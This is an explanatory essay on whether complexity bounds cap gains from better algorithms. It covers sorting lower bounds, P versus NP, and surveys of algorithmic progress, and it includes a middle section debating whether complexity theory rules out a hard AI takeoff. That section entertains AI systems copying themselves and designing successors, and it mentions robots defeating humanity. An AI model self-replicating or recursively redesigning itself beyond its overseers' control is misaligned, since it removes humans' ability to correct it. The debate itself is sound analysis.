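# Do complexity bounds limit the gains from better algorithms?

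## What do complexity bounds measure, and what counts as algorithmic progress?

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. Many of its best-known results are bounds, which are proved or conjectured limits on how fast any algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for computing an answer) can solve a given problem. For decades, better algorithms have let people get more out of the same machines. Whether complexity bounds cap these gains depends on exactly what the bounds measure. The question matters to computing generally, and to artificial intelligence in particular, where some forecasts rely heavily on expected gains from software.

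### Running time and its bounds

In this theory, a problem is a general task such as "put a list in order", and one particular list is an input to it. An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes as a function of n, the size of the input, which here is the number of items in the list. The formula for the running time depends on what n counts. The schoolbook method for multiplying two square tables of numbers (matrices) with N rows each takes about N³ steps, but each table holds N² entries, so the same method takes about n^1.5 steps if n counts entries. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, a survey of several decades of algorithm research, Sherry and Thompson (2021) express the running time of every matrix algorithm in terms of the number of entries so that they can compare it with the rest.

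Inputs of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Insertion sort, which inserts each item into its place among those before it, makes 999 comparisons on a list of 1,000 items already in order and 499,500 on the same list reversed. Most complexity bounds describe the worst case, which is the hardest input of a given size. An average-case figure requires an assumption about which inputs are likely. Sherry and Thompson use the worst case partly to avoid that assumption and partly because research papers report it most often.

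Their example of a running time is a method that alphabetises n filenames in 0.5(n² + n) operations. Theorists drop the half and the smaller term and write O(n²). Florida State University's *Asymptotic Relations and Notation* gives the standard definition, that g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that g(n) ≤ c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. If instead g(n) ≥ c·f(n) for some such constants, g(n) is Ω(f(n)). If both hold, g(n) is Θ(f(n)), as the filename method's running time is Θ(n²).

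The multiplier c is the constant factor, which the notation is designed to omit. An algorithm that takes 1,000n steps has a better growth rate than one that takes n² steps, but the n² algorithm is faster on every input with fewer than 1,000 items.

O gives an upper bound on growth and Ω a lower bound, but people confuse them. In *BIG OMICRON AND BIG OMEGA AND BIG THETA*, Donald Knuth (1976) complained of colleagues who rejected a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)". That bound alone doesn't justify rejecting the method, because its running time may grow much more slowly than n².

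An upper bound for a problem is a running time that some known algorithm never exceeds, up to a constant factor. A researcher proves one by presenting the algorithm. A lower bound is a running time that no algorithm can beat, again up to a constant factor. Lower bounds are harder to prove because the proof has to cover algorithms nobody has thought of yet. Each one holds in a stated model of computation, which lists the operations an algorithm may use. A gap between the best known upper and lower bounds can last a long time. Volker Strassen showed in the late 1960s that matrix multiplication needs fewer than N³ steps. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved a lower bound matching the best upper bound, with an exponent of 9/4, only in November 2026.

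### A lower bound in full: sorting by comparisons

Sorting has a lower bound with a short proof. Suppose an algorithm can get information about the items only by comparing two at a time to see which is larger. A list of n distinct items can arrive in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. The algorithm must rearrange each order differently, because a rearrangement that sorts one leaves every other one unsorted.

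Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons have at most 2^k possible sequences of outcomes. If 2^k is smaller than n!, the number of possible starting orders, then two different orders must produce the same sequence. The algorithm will rearrange both in the same way, so it will sort at least one of them incorrectly. A correct algorithm therefore needs 2^k ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!), where log₂(n!) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n!. For example, three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish at most four of them, so a third comparison is necessary.

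At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so n! ≥ (n/2)^(n/2) and log₂(n!) ≥ (n/2)·log₂(n/2), which is Ω(n log n). Stirling's approximation gives a closer estimate of log₂(n!), roughly n·log₂(n) − 1.44n.

For a million items, the bound is 18,488,885 comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, needs at most 18,951,425, about 2.5 percent more. So no comparison sort can halve merge sort's worst-case count on a million items. The same lower bound, log₂(n!), also applies to the average count over all starting orders.

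The Ω(n log n) lower bound for comparison sorting is about as firm as lower bounds get, but it still leaves a lot of room for faster sorting. It limits the number of comparisons, while users care about running time. A programmer who keeps the data in the processor's fastest memory, or runs many comparisons at once, might sort ten times faster with the same comparisons. This doesn't contradict the bound, since running times of 100·n·log n and 10·n·log n are both Ω(n log n). Nearly sorted lists can also take fewer comparisons, because the proof assumes that the input can be in any order.

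Sometimes an algorithm can avoid the comparison model altogether. A million ten-digit telephone numbers can be sorted by dealing them into ten piles by their last digit, gathering the piles in order, and repeating the process for each digit to the left. This takes ten rounds, or ten million placements, and never compares two numbers. For numbers of a fixed length, the running time is O(n), which would be impossible using comparisons alone. If all n numbers must differ, however, their length has to grow with log n, and with ten piles the number of placements again grows as n log n. Sherry and Thompson treat comparison sorting and non-comparison sorting as separate algorithm families, so they would not count a switch from one to the other as an improvement in either, however much time it saved.

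### P, NP and NP-hardness

For many practical problems, nobody has a useful lower bound in any general model. Theorists group these problems into classes instead. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning O(n^k) for some fixed k. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

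The theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that graph theorists call a clique. To check a proposed group, a program looks up all 44,850 pairs of users. A brute-force search among a billion users would have to go through about 10^2085 groups, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method. Yet with the group size fixed at 300, this search counts as polynomial, with an exponent of 300, so a polynomial algorithm can still be impractical. The problem becomes hard in the formal sense once the group size is part of the input.

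A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Researchers prove this with a reduction, a polynomial-time translation of any input of one problem into an input of another with the same answer. Because of these reductions, a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems that are also in NP are called NP-complete. Examples are Clique, deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match, and SAT, which is deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Fortnow puts the number of these mutually equivalent problems in the tens of thousands.

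NP-hardness is thus a conditional lower bound, meaning that it depends on an unproved conjecture. No algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026. Some sharper conditional bounds rested on stronger conjectures, and the best known of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out in October 2026 to be false.

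A proof settling whether P equals NP would not by itself determine which problems can be solved in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that SAT solvers and neural networks could work well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP.

### What a thousandfold speedup buys

How much extra speed helps depends on how quickly an algorithm's running time grows with input size. Suppose a computer can carry out 10^12 steps in the time available, and better hardware or more efficient code raises that to 10^15. The table gives the largest input each kind of algorithm can handle before and after, ignoring constant factors.

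| Running time | Example | Largest n, 10^12 steps | Largest n, 10^15 steps | Gain in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Finding the largest item in a list | 10^12 | 10^15 | × 1,000 |
| n log₂ n | Merge sort | 2.9 × 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^13 | × 780 |
| n² | Insertion sort | 1,000,000 | 31,600,000 | × 32 |
| n³ | Schoolbook multiplication of matrices with n rows | 10,000 | 100,000 | × 10 |
| 1.3^n | A hypothetical improved search | 105 | 131 | + 26 |
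| 2^(n/2) | Subset Sum | 79 | 99 | + 20 |
| 2^n | Traveling Salesman | 39 | 49 | + 10 |

A thousandfold speedup increases the solvable input size tenfold for an n³ algorithm, since 10³ is 1,000. For a 2^n algorithm it adds only about ten to that size, since 2^10 is 1,024, and the next thousandfold speedup adds only another ten. Traveling Salesman, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, and Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target, both have exponential algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for them still take roughly 2^n and 2^(n/2) time, respectively, and that the result that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't give a faster algorithm for either.

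The solvable size rises from 39 in the row for 2^n to 105 in the row for 1.3^n. Lowering the base from 2 to 1.3 multiplies the solvable size by log 2 / log 1.3, or about 2.6, on any budget. To get from 39 to 105 with the 2^n algorithm would require a machine about 7 × 10^19 times as fast. The improved algorithm is still exponential, so P ≠ NP, if true, does not rule it out. The problem's classification with respect to P and NP stays the same, even though a hundred-item problem can now be solved.

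### Two measures of progress

Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing hardware, or the same results from less hardware. Even for a problem with exact answers, there are two natural ways to measure it.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to divide the old algorithm's operation count by the new one's at the same input size n, as Sherry and Thompson do. Their example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force method that took O(n³) time and soon found one that took O(n²). That improvement is a thousandfold for a list of a thousand numbers and a millionfold for a list of a million, so the figure means little unless the list size is given with it. By 1982 Kadane had an O(n) algorithm, which brought the total gain for a million numbers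 to 10^12.

The other measure is the largest input an algorithm can solve on a fixed computing budget. Sherry and Thompson considered it but did not use it, because it requires an assumption about how much computing power the user has. That is a fair reason for a survey, but the two measures can rank the same pair of improvements in opposite orders. Suppose the budget is 10^12 steps, and one discovery takes a problem from n³ to n² steps while another takes a different problem from 2^n to 1.3^n. At the largest input each old algorithm could solve within the budget, the first discovery makes the computation about 10,000 times faster and the second about 20 million times faster. But the first makes the largest solvable input 100 times larger, and the second only 2.6 times larger.

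When running times are exponential, a single improvement can look enormous or negligible. In Sherry and Thompson's example, moving from 2^(2n) to 2^n at n = 1 billion gives a speedup by a factor of 2 to the power of one billion, but no computer could solve the problem even then. They therefore count every move from one exponential or factorial running time to another as no effective improvement. That is reasonable at the sizes they study, a thousand and up, but misleading at small sizes. In 10^12 steps, a program that tries all n! orders of n cities can handle 14 cities, while a 2^n algorithm can handle 39, enough to plan a delivery route with thirty stops.

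Both measures also require a problem with a definite right answer. Sherry and Thompson leave out algorithms that give approximate answers, savings in memory, and gains from spreading the same work over many processors. They observe that benchmarks such as chess ratings and weather prediction are not strictly comparable, because they lack either a mathematically defined problem or an answer that anyone can verify as optimal. Researchers who study neural networks adapt the first measure by holding performance fixed instead of input size. The resulting figure, called the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a new training method cuts the computation needed to match the old method's performance.

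### What a bound fixes and a forecast does not

A complexity bound applies to a specific problem, model of computation and guarantee. For sorting, the problem is to put the entire list in order, the model permits only comparisons, and the guarantee is a correct result on every possible list. If any of these is relaxed, the lower bound of 18,488,885 comparisons for a million items no longer applies. A shop that wants only its best-selling product out of a million can find it in 999,999 comparisons. A program can sort telephone numbers by their digits without comparing one number with another. Yesterday's sorted list with a few new entries is already nearly in order, so a suitable algorithm can sort it with far fewer comparisons.

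A forecast of gains from software doesn't fix the task, the operations allowed or the guarantee on the answer. If someone predicts that better programs will make a service ten times cheaper, programmers can meet that forecast by solving a neighbouring problem, using other operations, or accepting an answer that is usually right. The forecast conflicts with a complexity bound only if the gain requires an algorithm that the bound rules out for the same task, operations and guarantee. The gain must also be larger than constant factors could supply, and larger than the gap between the best known algorithm and the bound. How much of the work that computers do, in AI and elsewhere, meets these conditions is both an empirical and a mathematical question.

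## Why do some people think complexity theory limits smarter software?

Some of the most ambitious forecasts about software involve AI systems that design more capable successors. If each successor then built a better one, capability might rise from human level to far beyond it within weeks, a scenario called a hard takeoff. The science fiction writer Ramez Naam called this scenario "almost certainly wrong" in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an essay first published around the start of 2014 and later updated. He argued that the work of designing a mind probably grows faster than the ability of the mind that results, much as the running time of many algorithms grows faster than the size of their input.

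### Naam's arithmetic

Naam draws an analogy with computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, but chemists still struggle to simulate molecules because the computation required rises so steeply with the size of the system, N. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to N². Designing a mind of intelligence N might similarly take N² units of work.

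In the original version of the essay, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. If the team is at level 1 and does one unit of work per period, the AI is at level 2 and does two. Naam assumed that designing a mind at level N takes N² units of work, so the best mind the AI can design in one period is at level √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70 percent of its own level. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objected that the AI could easily copy itself, which would give it a "new" mind 100 percent as intelligent. The example is also inconsistent with Naam's assumption, because the team could design only a level-1 mind in one period and would need four periods to build an AI at level 2.

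The updated essay drops the 70 percent figure. Its new numbers follow if each AI works for four periods, as the team did. A mind at level L then does 4L units of work, enough to design a successor at level √(4L), or 2√L. The AI at level 2 designs one at level 2.83, which is 41 percent better (Naam rounds this to 40). The next gain is 19 percent and the one after that is 9 percent. The levels approach 4, where a mind can design only its equal, so no successor is more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

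Paul Baumbart, a reader of Naam's blog, graphed how intelligence would grow under various degrees of difficulty, and growth levelled off in every non-linear case he tried. The table applies the rule above to several powers of N. Each mind again gets as much time as the team took to build the first AI.

| Work needed to design level N | First four AIs | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| N | 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
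| N^1.1 | 2, 3.8, 6.7, 11.2 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 2, 3.2, 4.3, 5.3 | 8 |
| N² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| N³ | 2, 2.52, 2.72, 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very close to it. But with N^1.1 difficulty, the ceiling is still 2,048 times the level of the original team. Gwern similarly argues that the people who first described an intelligence explosion never required intelligence to grow forever, only to end up well above the human level.

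### Fixed time and fixed hardware

The ceilings in the table all depend on the assumption that every design project gets the same amount of time and the same hardware. Under N² difficulty, a mind at level L needs 4L² units of work to design one at level 2L, but it does only 4L units in the allotted time, so it needs L times as long. Getting from level 2 to level 4 takes twice the allotted time, from 4 to 8 takes four times, and from 8 to 16 takes eight times. Without the time limit, a single mind on a single computer would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

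It could also copy itself. With L copies sharing the work, a mind at level L can design one at level 2L in a single round, so intelligence doubles every round as long as the supply of computers does. This calculation favors the AI by assuming that copies divide the work perfectly and that a smarter mind needs no more hardware to run. But copying removes the ceiling even though the N² difficulty is unchanged. In a follow-up post that Gwern quotes, Naam acknowledged that the graph left out the benefit of new hardware over time.

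William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff is unlikely, partly because testing takes so long. He imagined a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas to test for improving itself. If each idea takes 12 hours of training and testing, and there are no spare computers to run trials in parallel, one round of improvement takes 1.4 years. But Hertling also expected computing to keep getting cheaper, so that the same AI would need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be an enormous number of copies, all running faster than a human thinks, so he thought the outcome could be drastic even if no single AI became much smarter.

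Naam also cites the chipmaker Intel as evidence. He describes corporations as superhuman intelligences that already work on improving themselves, and Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. Chips took a roughly constant time to double in power, which is well short of a hard takeoff but well above the gains of 41, 19 and 9 percent that the N² model predicts. A likely reason is that a company can add engineers and computers as its work gets harder, unlike the mind in the model.

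The N² has a deeper problem. In chemistry, N measures the size of an input, and the running time follows from the algorithm, but the level of a mind is not an input size. Baumbart's graph defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so a mind at level 2 does research twice as fast as one at level 1 by definition. How much research it takes to reach level 3 is an empirical question that can't be settled by a theorem.

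*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a more formal attempt to tie the design of minds to complexity theory. Its author supposes that every program has a score for how intelligently it behaves, so building an AI means searching for a program with a high score, and conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the program's length. If so, it is hard to explain how evolution produced intelligence. The author answers that evolution was extraordinarily lucky, and that we observe the lucky case because we are its product. One commenter replied that complexity theory is a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence, because that is a single task that doesn't grow. The author also granted that human-level AI might be feasible with available computers even if the general problem is exponential.

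### Problems that stay hard for any machine

Naam's argument is about the speed of improvement. Other writers have used complexity theory to argue that some tasks will remain too hard for machines, however much the machines improve.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the idea to jobs in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future*. NASA once employed people to do arithmetic by hand. Computers took over that work, but the agency now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human calculators in the 1960s. Myhrvold argues that this is because each gain in computing power opens up another class of problems, which people have to work out how to program. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, so he writes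 that, at least for now, people who can extend the range of problems computers can solve "need never fear for lack of work". He expects the same of AI because he sees intelligence, too, as a large collection of tasks that vary widely in complexity.

The theorems limit what any algorithm can do, but they don't show that people can exceed those limits. Myhrvold's own examples of impressive AI are programs that play chess and Go, and the best programs beat the best people at both games. Gwern observes that both are computationally hard in the sense that was supposed to protect mathematicians from AI.

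The most recent version of the argument comes from Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that people who fear superintelligent AI are reasoning about a word with no agreed mathematical meaning, so nobody can prove a theorem about intelligence or compute a bound on what it can achieve. Hardness has an exact definition, which doesn't depend on the details of the machine and covers every possible method of solution. If a problem is hard in this sense, Adams argues, even a superintelligence can't solve it efficiently. He thinks such problems come up often enough in nature to leave AI "boxed in", as people are, and that engineers could build further barriers out of them, as cryptographers already do.

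Adams published the essay in April 2026 on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm whose blog also explains why it backed particular companies. He opposes halting AI research or nationalising the industry, and a firm that invests in technology has a stake in that debate, but this doesn't make his argument wrong. Its best point is the demand for precision, which also applies to the claim that hard problems limit AI. Anyone making that claim has to state which tasks an AI would need to perform and then show that those tasks are hard in the form in which the AI would meet them. Adams lists planning the shortest tour, satisfying a logical formula and packing a bag with the most valuable items, all of which are hard in general. He doesn't show that an AI would need to solve them in general to become powerful or dangerous, and he says he has no exact translation from cryptography to AI safety.

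*P ?= NP* (Aaronson 2017), a survey of the P versus NP problem, gives the most direct reply to such arguments. If P ≠ NP, the limit applies to all classical digital computation, and plausibly to human brains as well, so it doesn't distinguish people from machines. Aaronson writes that to defeat humanity, robots would need to be smarter than people and have better heuristics (methods that usually work well but carry no guarantee of speed or quality), but they wouldn't need to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. Human heuristics came from evolution, and no theorem shows that they are close to the best possible.

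### The premises behind the argument

Gwern tried to write out the whole argument with its gaps filled in. In slightly simplified form, it has five main premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Nobody can solve tasks in these classes except on small inputs.
3. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger inputs than its rivals.
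4. Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, an AI that becomes the best agent in the world will have little effect. Gwern accepts that this conclusion follows but considers every premise questionable or false. Complexity theory is relevant only to the first three, and it provides only part of the support they need.

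Traveling Salesman has been proven NP-hard when an algorithm must find the shortest tour for every possible set of cities. Whether people who plan journeys need to solve that version is an empirical question. A delivery firm may be content with a tour that is nearly the shortest, or its customers may be laid out in a way that makes the search easier. Sometimes it is also possible to find the shortest tour. Gwern cites an exact solution for 85,900 cities, whereas an algorithm that takes 2^n steps could handle only 39 cities in a trillion steps.

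The premise about small inputs is not a theorem. If P ≠ NP, the running time of any algorithm for an NP-hard problem must eventually outgrow every polynomial, but the inputs may have to be very large before that matters. Aaronson mentions a hypothetical algorithm that takes 1.0000001^n steps, which is exponential but comes to only about 22,000 steps at n = 100 million. Researchers have found from experience that the running times of real algorithms for hard problems seldom grow this slowly, but this doesn't follow from P ≠ NP.

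How far the best agent can get ahead of its rivals depends on what kind of advantage it has. If they all run the same 2^n algorithm, a thousand times more computing power lets the best one handle only about ten more items, as the argument requires. Gwern replies that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, which might double the size of the input or multiply it by ten. This is true for polynomial algorithms, but with a 2^n algorithm, going from 39 items to 78 requires a machine about 550 billion times as fast. Constant-factor speedups are therefore a poor answer for exponential algorithms, which are the cases the argument relies on. Better algorithms are a much stronger answer, since lowering the base of the exponential multiplies the solvable size. Heuristics that do well on the inputs that actually occur are also a much stronger answer,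 since P ≠ NP doesn't prevent one agent from having much better heuristics than another.

The part of the argument about rewards falls outside complexity theory, because the running time of the best algorithm doesn't determine how reward varies with performance. That depends on the task. Gwern's examples come mostly from competition, where a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a great deal by removing the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes, while a family on holiday would gain almost nothing from a route 1 percent shorter.

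Gwern also compares animal brains. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it would be hard to argue that it is 284 times as clever. Humans have about 86 billion, or 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans have remade much of the planet. The comparison is loose, because there is no common scale for the intelligence of flies and people, and humans differ from cats in more than neuron count. But it does show that an input with diminishing returns can still have enormous consequences.

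The last premise fails wherever advantages build up. An investor who earns 1 percent a year more than a rival will have twice the rival's money after 70 years if they start with the same amount. Gwern gives a chess example in which a 2016 program has an expected score of 0.94 per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If every game has a winner, the program wins a five-game match about 99.8 percent of the time.

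Errors build up in the same way, however. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, objected that an agent which relies on approximations will accumulate uncertainty. If each of a plan's 20 steps independently works 99 percent of the time, the whole plan works only 82 percent of the time. An AI that avoids hard problems by accepting answers that are usually right can still fail when a long plan depends on all of them.

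The argument also has to assume that if each AI changes little, all of them together change little. Hertling used chess to answer this too. He wrote that since 2005, programs on ordinary commercial hardware have been able to beat the strongest human players. There may be a few thousand very strong players in the world, but millions of computers can run the best program. Copying the program adds to the world's supply of strong play without improving the program.

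### Hard in theory and hard in practice

Despite these objections, complexity theory is relevant to what software can do. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that it has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. Aaronson reports a strong correlation between problems with polynomial-time algorithms and problems that people can solve efficiently in practice. Most of the problems in P that computer scientists care about have algorithms that take linear, quadratic or cubic time. For most of those outside P, every known algorithm takes c^n time, with c well above 1. There are exceptions in both directions, but someone who knows only that a problem is NP-hard has good reason to expect trouble with large inputs.

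A Reddit user who studies complexity theory and posts as lazygraduatestudent made a similar case in reply to Gwern's essay. The commenter agreed that constant factors, average cases and unproved conjectures are all valid objections to complexity barriers, and said theorists know them well. But many problems are difficult in practice, and there are also theoretical reasons to think they are truly hard. One example is working out who would win a game of Go, and by how much, from a randomly chosen position. A quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not manage it before the heat death of the universe. The commenter added that an AI doesn't need to solve Go in this sense, because it only has to beat people, who can't solve it either.

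lazygraduatestudent also held that hard problems arise naturally and that nobody can always get around them. Gwern answered that Go boards don't come up in nature. The weather does, and it is chaotic, yet forecasts have improved enormously, and people may be able to control some of what they can't predict. This is the real disagreement between them. Both accept that hard problems exist and that people can sometimes avoid them, and neither has a count of how often.

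The commenter also suggested that designing intelligent systems might be one of the hard problems. If people took 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as a human, the AI might need another 100 years to improve its own design by a factor of two, even with much more computing power. The figures are invented, but the possibility is reasonable and doesn't depend on Naam's N² rule or on a ceiling. Gwern replied that the field was only about 60 years old and had been making good progress.

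Aaronson also questions how much the success of heuristics shows. People rarely attempt problems they believe are hopeless, so practical experience comes mostly from problems that turned out to be manageable. His example is the search for a 10-megabyte program that would reproduce most of Wikipedia within a reasonable time. A candidate is easy to check by running it and comparing the output. Finding one might be feasible if P = NP and the algorithm were fast in practice, but today nobody would try to do it by brute force, so nobody records a failure. Measurements of algorithmic progress can be biased in the same way, because researchers tend to build benchmarks from problems they can make some headway on.

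## How many problems already have the best possible algorithm?

One way to reduce this bias is to let textbook authors choose the problems. Sherry and Thompson compared courses at 20 leading computer science departments and picked the 11 subfields with the most overlap. They took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57 because some subfields are too young to have early ones. From these books they listed 113 algorithm families, each made up of all the algorithms that solve the same problem, and used 1,137 research papers to trace their histories.

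A new algorithm counts as an improvement here only if it lowers the growth rate of the worst-case running time. By that standard, the average family of algorithms has eight members but only 1.44 improvements on the first one.

### How fast the families improved

To compare software with hardware, Sherry and Thompson turned each family's total gain into a yearly rate. For example, suppose the best algorithm appeared 40 years after the first and needs a million times fewer steps. The rate is then 41 percent a year. Their hardware figure comes from SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed, for 1978 to 2017.

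| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The improvement rates rise with input size because an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly saves more on larger inputs. The median family improves faster than hardware only when inputs reach about a trillion items. Just under half of the families show little or no improvement even on large inputs. At the other extreme, 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. Those rates are hard to interpret as savings, since nobody could have run the exponential algorithm on a million items. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, used a list of 128 families and got almost the same results, so the findings don't depend much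 on which problems are included.

Progress of this kind has slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the families known at the time, but in the 2010s they improved only 7 percent. Sherry and Thompson suggested that this may be because the easy discoveries are gone, researchers have moved on to approximate methods, or many algorithms are already as good as they can get. In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, Liu (2021) tested the last explanation by collecting lower bounds for the same 113 families.

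### How two bounds meet

One of Liu's examples is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order of multiplying a sequence of matrices that takes the least computation. Suppose A has 6 rows and 5 columns, B has 5 rows and 8 columns, and C has 8 rows and 4 columns. The product ABC is the same whether a program starts with AB or with BC, but starting with AB takes 6 × 5 × 8 + 6 × 8 × 4 = 432 multiplications of individual numbers, and starting with BC takes 5 × 8 × 4 + 6 × 5 × 4 = 280.

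Three matrices can be multiplied in only two orders, but 20 matrices allow about 1.8 billion, and the number grows exponentially. Trying every order gave the first upper bound. In 1973 Godbole found a much faster method using dynamic programming, a technique from the 1950s that solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. The program finds the order that takes the least computation for every pair of neighbouring matrices, then for every run of three, and so on up to the whole chain. For each run, it only has to compare the places to split it for the final multiplication, because it has already calculated the least computation needed for each side. A chain of 20 matrices has only 1,330 of these splits to check, and the number grows as n³. In the early 1980s Hu and Shing restated the problem as cutting a polygon into triangles, which reduced the running time to O(n log n).

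The first lower bound was Ω(n), because any algorithm has to read the dimensions of all n matrices. Liu calls a bound of this kind trivial. Ramanan raised it to Ω(n log n) in 1991, also using polygons, and Bradford, Choppella and Rawlins found a more direct proof in 1995. This bound matches the growth rate of Hu and Shing's algorithm, so no later algorithm can have a better one. Their algorithm had been optimal, up to a constant factor, for about a decade before anyone proved it.

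### Liu's count

For each of the 113 families, Liu divided the best upper bound by the best lower bound. The two bounds already matched, up to a constant factor, in 64 percent of the families. In another 15 percent, the ratio grew more slowly than n, which Liu describes as very close to optimal. An exponential improvement remained possible in only 4 families.

The 15 percent may have more room for improvement than that description suggests. A problem whose bounds differ by a factor of √n would fall into this group, yet that gap would allow a thousandfold speedup on an input of a million items. Matrix multiplication was in the group in 2021, and its bounds did not meet until the OpenAI proof of November 2026 that Aaronson recounts.

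More than half of the lower bounds in Liu's appendix are trivial, but a trivial bound is sometimes enough to show that an algorithm's growth rate can't improve. For example, any algorithm for the maximum subarray problem has to read all n numbers, so none can have a better growth rate than Kadane's algorithm, which takes O(n) time. Of the 50 polynomial-time families with matching bounds, 32 are linear like this one, 12 grow as n log n and 6 are quadratic. Other trivial bounds are much less informative. Liu lists only a trivial bound for factoring whole numbers, so the table doesn't rule out a fast method.

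The treatment of NP-hard problems makes a bigger difference to the total. Liu counts them as having matching bounds, assuming that P ≠ NP. Because the thesis groups all running times above polynomial into one "exponential" category, that assumption puts the upper and lower bounds in the same category. But it doesn't show that the best known algorithm is optimal in the usual sense. P ≠ NP would still allow a running time of n^(log n), which grows far more slowly than 2^n. The table counts Subset Sum as having matching bounds, although P ≠ NP doesn't imply that 2^(n/2) is the best possible running time. The figure of 4 out of 113 also depends on this grouping, because it leaves out any improvement from one exponential running time to another.

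Liu also treats lower bounds that depend on a conjecture as if they were proven. About 15 percent of the bounds are conditional, and most of these assume only that P ≠ NP. The bounds for maximum flow and for sequence alignment (finding the fewest single-letter edits that turn one string into another) instead assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis implies the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the October 2026 result that Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* refuted both hypotheses.

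Two later papers from the same research group give different figures for the share of problems that already have asymptotically optimal algorithms. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026) report around half in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, while Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report 64 percent in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*. Both papers cite Liu's thesis and a 2023 working paper by Liu and four co-authors. Neither paper explains the difference, but the NP-hard problems probably account for it. Sixty-four percent of the 113 families is 72, and Liu's appendix marks 17 families as NP-hard or harder. Removing those 17 leaves 55, or 49 percent of the 113.

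Around half is the better estimate of how often the growth rate has reached a known limit, but even that is probably too high for problems in general. Liu points out that textbook problems tend to be very well studied, so researchers have had more time to finish the work on them.

### Memory use

These counts all concern the number of steps an algorithm takes. Rome and colleagues extended the list to 118 families and examined how much working memory the algorithms need, beyond the space for the input and output. They had to derive most of the memory figures for the roughly 800 algorithms themselves, because only 14 percent of the original papers had analysed memory.

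In nearly 80 percent of the families, the growth rate of memory use has not improved since the first algorithm. There was often little to gain, since in 84 percent of families the most memory-efficient algorithm uses memory that grows no faster than the input. Researchers may also have paid less attention to memory.

The other 20 percent of families did improve, and this matters because many programs spend more time fetching data than calculating with it. Processors have sped up much more than the main memory that supplies them with data. Rome and colleagues estimate that memory access has become only 3 percent faster per year since 2000. On large inputs, the savings from the improved families outpaced the gains in memory speed.

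In 17 percent of the families, no single algorithm is best for both time and memory, so the choice between fewer steps and less space depends on the machine. An algorithm that matches the lower bound on steps can still be the slower option in practice if its data don't fit in fast memory.

### Measured performance in six fields

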